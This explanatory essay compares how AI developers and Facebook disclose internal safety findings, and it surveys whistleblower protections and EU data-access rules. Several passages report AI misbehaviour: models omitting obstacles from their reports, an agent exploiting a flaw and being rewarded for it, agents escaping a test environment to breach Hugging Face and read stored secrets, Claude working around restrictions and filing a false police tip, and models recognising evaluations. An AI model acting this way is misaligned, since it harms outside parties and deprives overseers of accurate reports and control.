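Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in September 2026, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake.

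Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Coxon gave a judgement and disclosed no hidden test results. Hubinger's 10% estimate was also a judgement, since nobody has the data to calculate such a probability. His remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one. Zuckerberg flatly denied Haugen's similar accusation against Facebook. Anthropic would find it hard to deny Coxon's warning after its own head of alignment science endorsed it.

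David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's culture was "broken". OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

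Robinson's opinion deserves more weight than most because he saw OpenAI's safety evidence before each launch. But his main argument is about how the company works, and he supported it with the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. Confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements may discourage other former employees from saying all they know. The resignations are good evidence that some well-informed people think the companies are taking unacceptable risks, but weak evidence that the companies have concealed particular findings.

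### What AI developers disclose about themselves

AI developers routinely publish system cards, which report safety tests of the models they release and often include bad results. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published at launch, also says that in two tests the models were more likely than the previous model to leave obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, out of their reports. Customers who rely on those reports would want to know this.

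Developers also publish incident reports. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a security flaw to copy the original, and the training system rewarded it for succeeding. The report is unusually candid because it identifies a fault in how the company builds its models.

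In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

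One of the incidents went unreported for about two months. In July, a small version of Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Either Anthropic didn't notice what Claude had done, which means its monitoring was poor, or it noticed and waited, which means it withheld information the police needed. These explanations have different implications for the company's honesty, and the length of the delay doesn't show which is right.

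The table compares how long some findings took to become public.

| Finding | When it arose | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's "one in three" slide | November 2019 | September 2021 | Haugen's leak |
| Facebook's internal review of cross-check | 2019 | September 2021 | Haugen's leak |
| OpenAI's agents accessing the internet without permission | May 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI's report, after the Hugging Face breach |
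| Claude's false police tip | July 2026 | October 2026 | Disclosure by Anthropic |

The AI companies published the information themselves after about three months, compared with roughly two years for Facebook. But the table includes only findings that became public, so it omits any that AI companies still keep private. The disclosures also weren't entirely voluntary. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed only afterward that their models had hacked real systems, as Axios reported. By early August, 15 states were demanding more information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

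### The four kinds of gap in AI

All four kinds of gap between public claims and internal knowledge have some counterpart in AI, but the evidence is uneven.

| Kind of gap | Closest AI example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents contradict a claim | Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's "highly isolated" test environment | Documented by a leak and by OpenAI's own report |
| A true figure answers a different question | OpenAI's 65% reduction in unsatisfactory responses, without the rate | Visible in the published post |
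| A company leaves out a finding | Details of OpenAI's 80 or more loss-of-control incidents | Alleged by California |
| A company doesn't study a question | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT before late 2025 | Lack of routine testing documented, reason unknown |

Test scores are likely to become the most common source of the second kind. A system card reports how a model behaved in tests, while users want to know how it will behave in ordinary use. The two can differ if the model recognises a test and behaves better as a result. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can treat the scores with caution. A company that advertised the scores without the warning would repeat Facebook's mistake with the proactive rate.

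OpenAI's October 2025 post contains the best evidence of the fourth kind. The company said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years by then, so OpenAI had released several models without routinely testing for these problems. The company had done some research on emotional reliance, and there is no sign that anyone ordered staff to avoid the subject, as Meta's virtual reality researchers say happened to them. OpenAI may simply have been slow to recognise the problem.

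Kate Blocker of Children and Screens, a nonprofit that studies digital media and child development, says that AI companies study how their models behave, but that there is too little research on how chatbots affect children's development (TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*). Meta's court losses, in which its own studies served as evidence, give AI companies a reason not to do this research. But the lack of research doesn't prove that a company has avoided it, particularly since effects on development take years to appear.

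### Where the comparison with social media breaks down

Haugen's objection that outsiders can't examine a Facebook feed applies much less to a released chatbot, because researchers can open an account, ask the same question a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. Common Sense Media found faults in ChatGPT's teenage version without a leak. But only OpenAI can see what hundreds of millions of people ask it, so no outsider could have produced the 0.15% estimate.

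Outsiders also test some AI models before release, a practice with no close equivalent in social media. In 2024, British and American government institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their results. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Such checks make it riskier for a developer to exaggerate a model's safety, but they are weaker when the developer decides what the testers can see, as Meta could in its work with academics.

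An AI company is also more directly responsible for what its product says. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling content differs from a company that produces it. Meta can say that it failed to catch another person's misconduct when someone bullies a teenager on Instagram, but not when its own chatbot flirts with a child. Because an AI company's internal rules and tests describe its own product, they are more revealing than a social media company's moderation statistics.

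AI developers also publicise the dangers of their technology, whereas Facebook's executives tended to play down the dangers of theirs. This makes it harder to accuse AI developers of hiding that AI could be dangerous. But a warning that future AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't disclose specific recent incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test. Such warnings can also be good for business, since a product powerful enough to be dangerous sounds useful. They can count against a company in court, however. California notes in its complaint that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. California can therefore begin with public statements to show what OpenAI knew, without first needing internal documents as Meta's opponents did.

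The most important difference from social media may be that AI companies use powerful models internally that they never release. Instagram affected teenagers through an app that millions of people could see, but the main model behind the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Outsiders couldn't have tested it, and a system card for a released model wouldn't have covered it. OpenAI had also made the model less likely to refuse hacking tasks in order to measure what it could do, so tests of ChatGPT would have revealed little about the danger.

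Hugging Face found out because the agents attacked its servers. The same models also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Nobody outside OpenAI could have detected that access, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it in its report.

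## How insiders can disclose safety findings, and what protects them

When only a company's staff can see a danger, the public finds out if the company discloses it or if an employee takes the risk of disclosing it. US law strongly protects people who tell regulators that a company misled its investors, and Frances Haugen's lawyers built her complaints around that protection. It gives much less protection to someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law, as AI staff may need to. California and the European Union now protect some of these warnings, but their laws have large gaps. Compulsory data access and publication don't require an employee to take a risk, but they are too new to have much of a track record.

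### Haugen's complaints to the SEC

Haugen contacted John Tye, a founder of Whistleblower Aid, in the spring of 2021. Her disclosure to the SEC then took four steps:

1. Her lawyers divided the documents by subject, such as hate speech, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking.
2. For each subject, they compared public statements by Facebook's executives with internal documents that seemed to conflict with them.
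3. They argued that the difference would have mattered to investors, which could make the statements a breach of securities law.
4. They filed the complaints. A whistleblower with a lawyer can do this anonymously, and Haugen went by "Sean" until she revealed her identity on television that October.

The legal theory was plausible because Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data.

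The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans employers from punishing people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10–30% of them. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the agency. Haugen had already left Facebook, so this rule probably mattered more to her than the ban on firing.

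None of this clearly covered Haugen's dealings with The Wall Street Journal. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees who report fraud against investors to Congress. But in a 2011 case against Boeing, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the act doesn't protect leaks to the press. Facebook didn't sue Haugen, so no court decided whether she had broken her duty of confidentiality.

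No public SEC case against Facebook is known to have come from Haugen's complaints. The agency keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it took the complaints. The documents had more effect elsewhere. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of investors, and a group of states opened the consumer protection investigation that led to the Oakland trial and the 2026 settlement. The main benefit to Haugen of going to the SEC may have been legal protection.

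### Dangers that break no law

The SEC route requires the company to have made a misleading statement to investors. Suppose a researcher finds that a new feature makes 5% of teenage users sleep badly, and the company has never said anything about teenagers' sleep. The company has deceived no investor and probably broken no law, so the researcher would have little protection. If the company had told investors that the feature was harmless, reporting the same finding to the SEC could be protected, so staff can have less protection at a company that keeps quiet about a risk than at one that lies about it.

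*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who saw, before the Hugging Face breach, that the test environment might fail and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. A federal statute covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only when government employees make them. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception.

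The employee might have been better protected after July 21, when OpenAI publicly called the environment "highly isolated", but by then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A misleading public statement can break California law, and the state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations to the authorities.

Trade secrets law has a similar limit. Since 2016, federal law has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

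### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Contracts can also keep insiders from speaking publicly. Facebook fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in 2017. She signed a severance agreement in which she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that Meta said in court she received $780,000 in return. Her lawsuit, *SWW Complaint* (2026), says she had no reasonable alternative to signing because she needed health insurance for herself and her two children while she recovered from a life-threatening childbirth.

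She filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Department of Justice in March 2025. That month she also published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses executives of sexual harassment and describes the company's efforts to enter China. Meta began an emergency arbitration on March 7. Five days later, after a hearing she didn't attend, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising the company. Her lawyers say Meta sent notice of the hearing to an email address it knew she no longer used.

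The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the ruling "affirms" that the "false and defamatory" book should never have come out, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025), but he overstated the ruling. Her lawyers say in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Meta based its request entirely on the non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism whether or not it is true. The book may contain errors, but an order enforcing that clause is poor evidence of them.

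Wynn-Williams testified to the Senate in April 2025 despite the order, but she has had to be very careful about what she says elsewhere. Ortutay (2026) reported in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach. Sixteen breaches would cost her more than her severance payment. In 2026 she sat on a panel at a British literary festival without speaking, and according to her lawsuit, Meta objected even to that because the other panellists were critics of the company.

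In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and halt the arbitration. She has three main arguments:

- The order restricts her speech before anyone has decided whether the restriction is justified, which she says violates the First Amendment.
- A 2022 law lets people with sexual harassment claims refuse arbitration that they agreed to before the dispute arose.
- Meta had promised not to do this. In 2018 it said it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and in 2022 it told shareholders that it didn't enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful conduct at work.

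Meta says she took a large payment and then broke the agreement, and calls her book "divorced from reality". Its contract argument is serious, since she accepted the money and the terms were clear. The 2022 statement also covers only part of the book, because Facebook's plans for China aren't a workplace matter. But if her lawyers have described the statement accurately, Meta gave shareholders an assurance about harassment and is now enforcing a clause that stops a former employee from discussing it.

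A judge heard arguments in August 2026. The dispute was evidently still going in December, when the journalist Emily Maitlis accused Meta of using "Orwellian tactics to erase her altogether" (Maitlis, 2026, *Emily Maitlis’s diary*).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who left OpenAI had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released most former employees from the agreements.

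In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms.

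In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over similar agreements, which discouraged employees from reporting to the agency. OpenAI is not known to have received a public penalty after the complaint, so publicity seems to have done more than the SEC to change the company's terms. Publicity is an unreliable safeguard, because in this case it depended on someone being willing to lose a great deal of money.

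### Whistleblower rules for AI staff

Legislators have since written protections specifically for AI. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and the main proposal in Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection in force since August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees, plus contractors in the 2026 version |
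| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | The employer, federal agencies or Congress |
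| Remedy | A lawsuit to stop retaliation, with legal fees if the employee wins | Compensation and other remedies under national law | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit for reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations, no single incident would involve more than 50 people. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify.

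SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Safety staff can report a breach of that ban without showing that 50 people might die. Other employees can probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, because such a statement would violate a state statute. The ban may be the most useful part of SB 53 for exposing gaps between public claims and internal findings, but it doesn't cover statements about everyday harms such as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

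Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But SB 53 often wouldn't cover concerns about child safety.

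European protection covers a wider range of people. The AI Office opened an encrypted online channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. A whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. Haugen had no equivalent right. The report must concern a breach of the AI Act, but developers of the most powerful models have a duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one could itself be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but may struggle to enforce a European country's ban on retaliation against an American employer.

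The federal bill would fill the largest gap by protecting people who warn about dangers that break no law. It would also bar companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into arbitration under agreements signed in advance. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress tries to pass every year. Congress had passed neither version by late August 2026, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The bill wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists, so someone who also went to the press, as Haugen did, would still take a legal risk.

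There is little evidence yet on how well AI whistleblower laws work. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received under SB 53. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because staff may have few concerns or may be afraid to report them.

### Data access and audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders a way to study large platforms without a leak. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request data that the public can't see:

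1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and explains how the data would help to study a serious risk to people in the EU, such as harm to children.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure.
3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

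The last step differs greatly from Meta's own data programme, over which Jason Sattizahn says the company keeps an effective veto. The EU's rules also list the results of tests on new features among the data that researchers might request. In principle, a researcher could have asked for the results of Project Daisy, Instagram's experiment with hidden likes, without waiting for Haugen. But researchers have to know what to ask for, and they can't request a study that the company never ran.

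Companies have resisted even the simpler duty to let researchers collect public posts. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. A legal right to data therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers get it. The right to internal data is too new to judge by its published results, since such projects often take years.

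The DSA also requires platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit and publish the report, though they can remove confidential information. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, whereas Meta and the states will choose one jointly under the 2026 settlement. DSA auditors mainly check whether a platform has met its legal duties, so a platform could pass because it has a process for assessing risks to teenagers, without parents learning how many teenagers receive sexual advances.

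Trade secrets are a real concern when researchers want the details of a ranking system, which a competitor could copy. They are a much weaker reason to withhold the number of teenagers who saw self-harm videos. That figure might embarrass a company, but a rival couldn't build a product with it. Privacy is a stronger objection, because records of what someone watched can identify them even without a name. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring researchers to work inside a secure system and take away only aggregate results.

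Access could also discourage companies from doing research, though this seems less likely for routine product tests, which they need to run their business, than for surveys of well-being.

The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't cover most of an AI developer's internal testing. In July 2026, US House members from both parties introduced a bill proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier AI developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or physical injury. An episode like the Hugging Face breach might therefore go unreported unless it fits another category.

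### Compulsory user surveys

Arturo Béjar's proposal for regular published surveys of teenagers' bad experiences is narrower and would be easier to carry out. In his 2023 testimony, he said regulators would have to compel companies to run and publish the surveys, and suggested that the results appear alongside financial reports. He thought this would need no large investment in moderators or technology and wouldn't significantly affect profits. If Meta bases targets and staffing on its metrics, as he says, a published figure for unwanted sexual advances would give managers a reason to reduce it.

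Instagram's BEEF survey is good evidence that companies can collect such figures. The evidence that publication would make teenagers safer is weaker, and comes mostly from Béjar's knowledge of how Meta works. Meta reduced the prevalence of hate speech while it was publishing that figure, but might have done so anyway.

Publishing percentages for whole age groups poses little risk to privacy, because they don't identify anyone. Béjar rejects Meta's claim that working closely with outside experts would violate users' privacy. He says his teams at Facebook regularly worked closely with them, and that outsiders can work under the company's own privacy rules or with anonymised data.

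A bigger problem is that companies could manipulate the survey. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 teenage users, of whom 130 received an unwanted advance in the past week. The first surveys everyone and reports 13%. The second surveys only those who have used the app for at least five years, whose rate is 6%, and so looks less than half as dangerous. Regulators could prevent this by setting the questions and the sampling method themselves and having an auditor check the responses. They would also need to keep the wording the same from year to year, or a company could improve its results by changing the question.

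A compulsory survey would discourage research less than a leak does, because if every large platform has to ask the same questions, none gains an advantage by avoiding them. This applies only to the required questions. If companies had to publish all their internal research, they would still have the same reason to avoid studies with awkward answers, and staff might write less frankly about their findings.

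The same approach could work for chatbots. OpenAI has already published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or emotional reliance, so a regulator could require every large developer to report such figures on a fixed schedule. The companies would first have to agree on definitions, because each now uses its own software to decide which conversations count. A survey would also miss dangers that users never see, such as an agent escaping from a test inside the company. The public would still depend on incident reports, outside inspectors or an employee willing to speak to learn about those.
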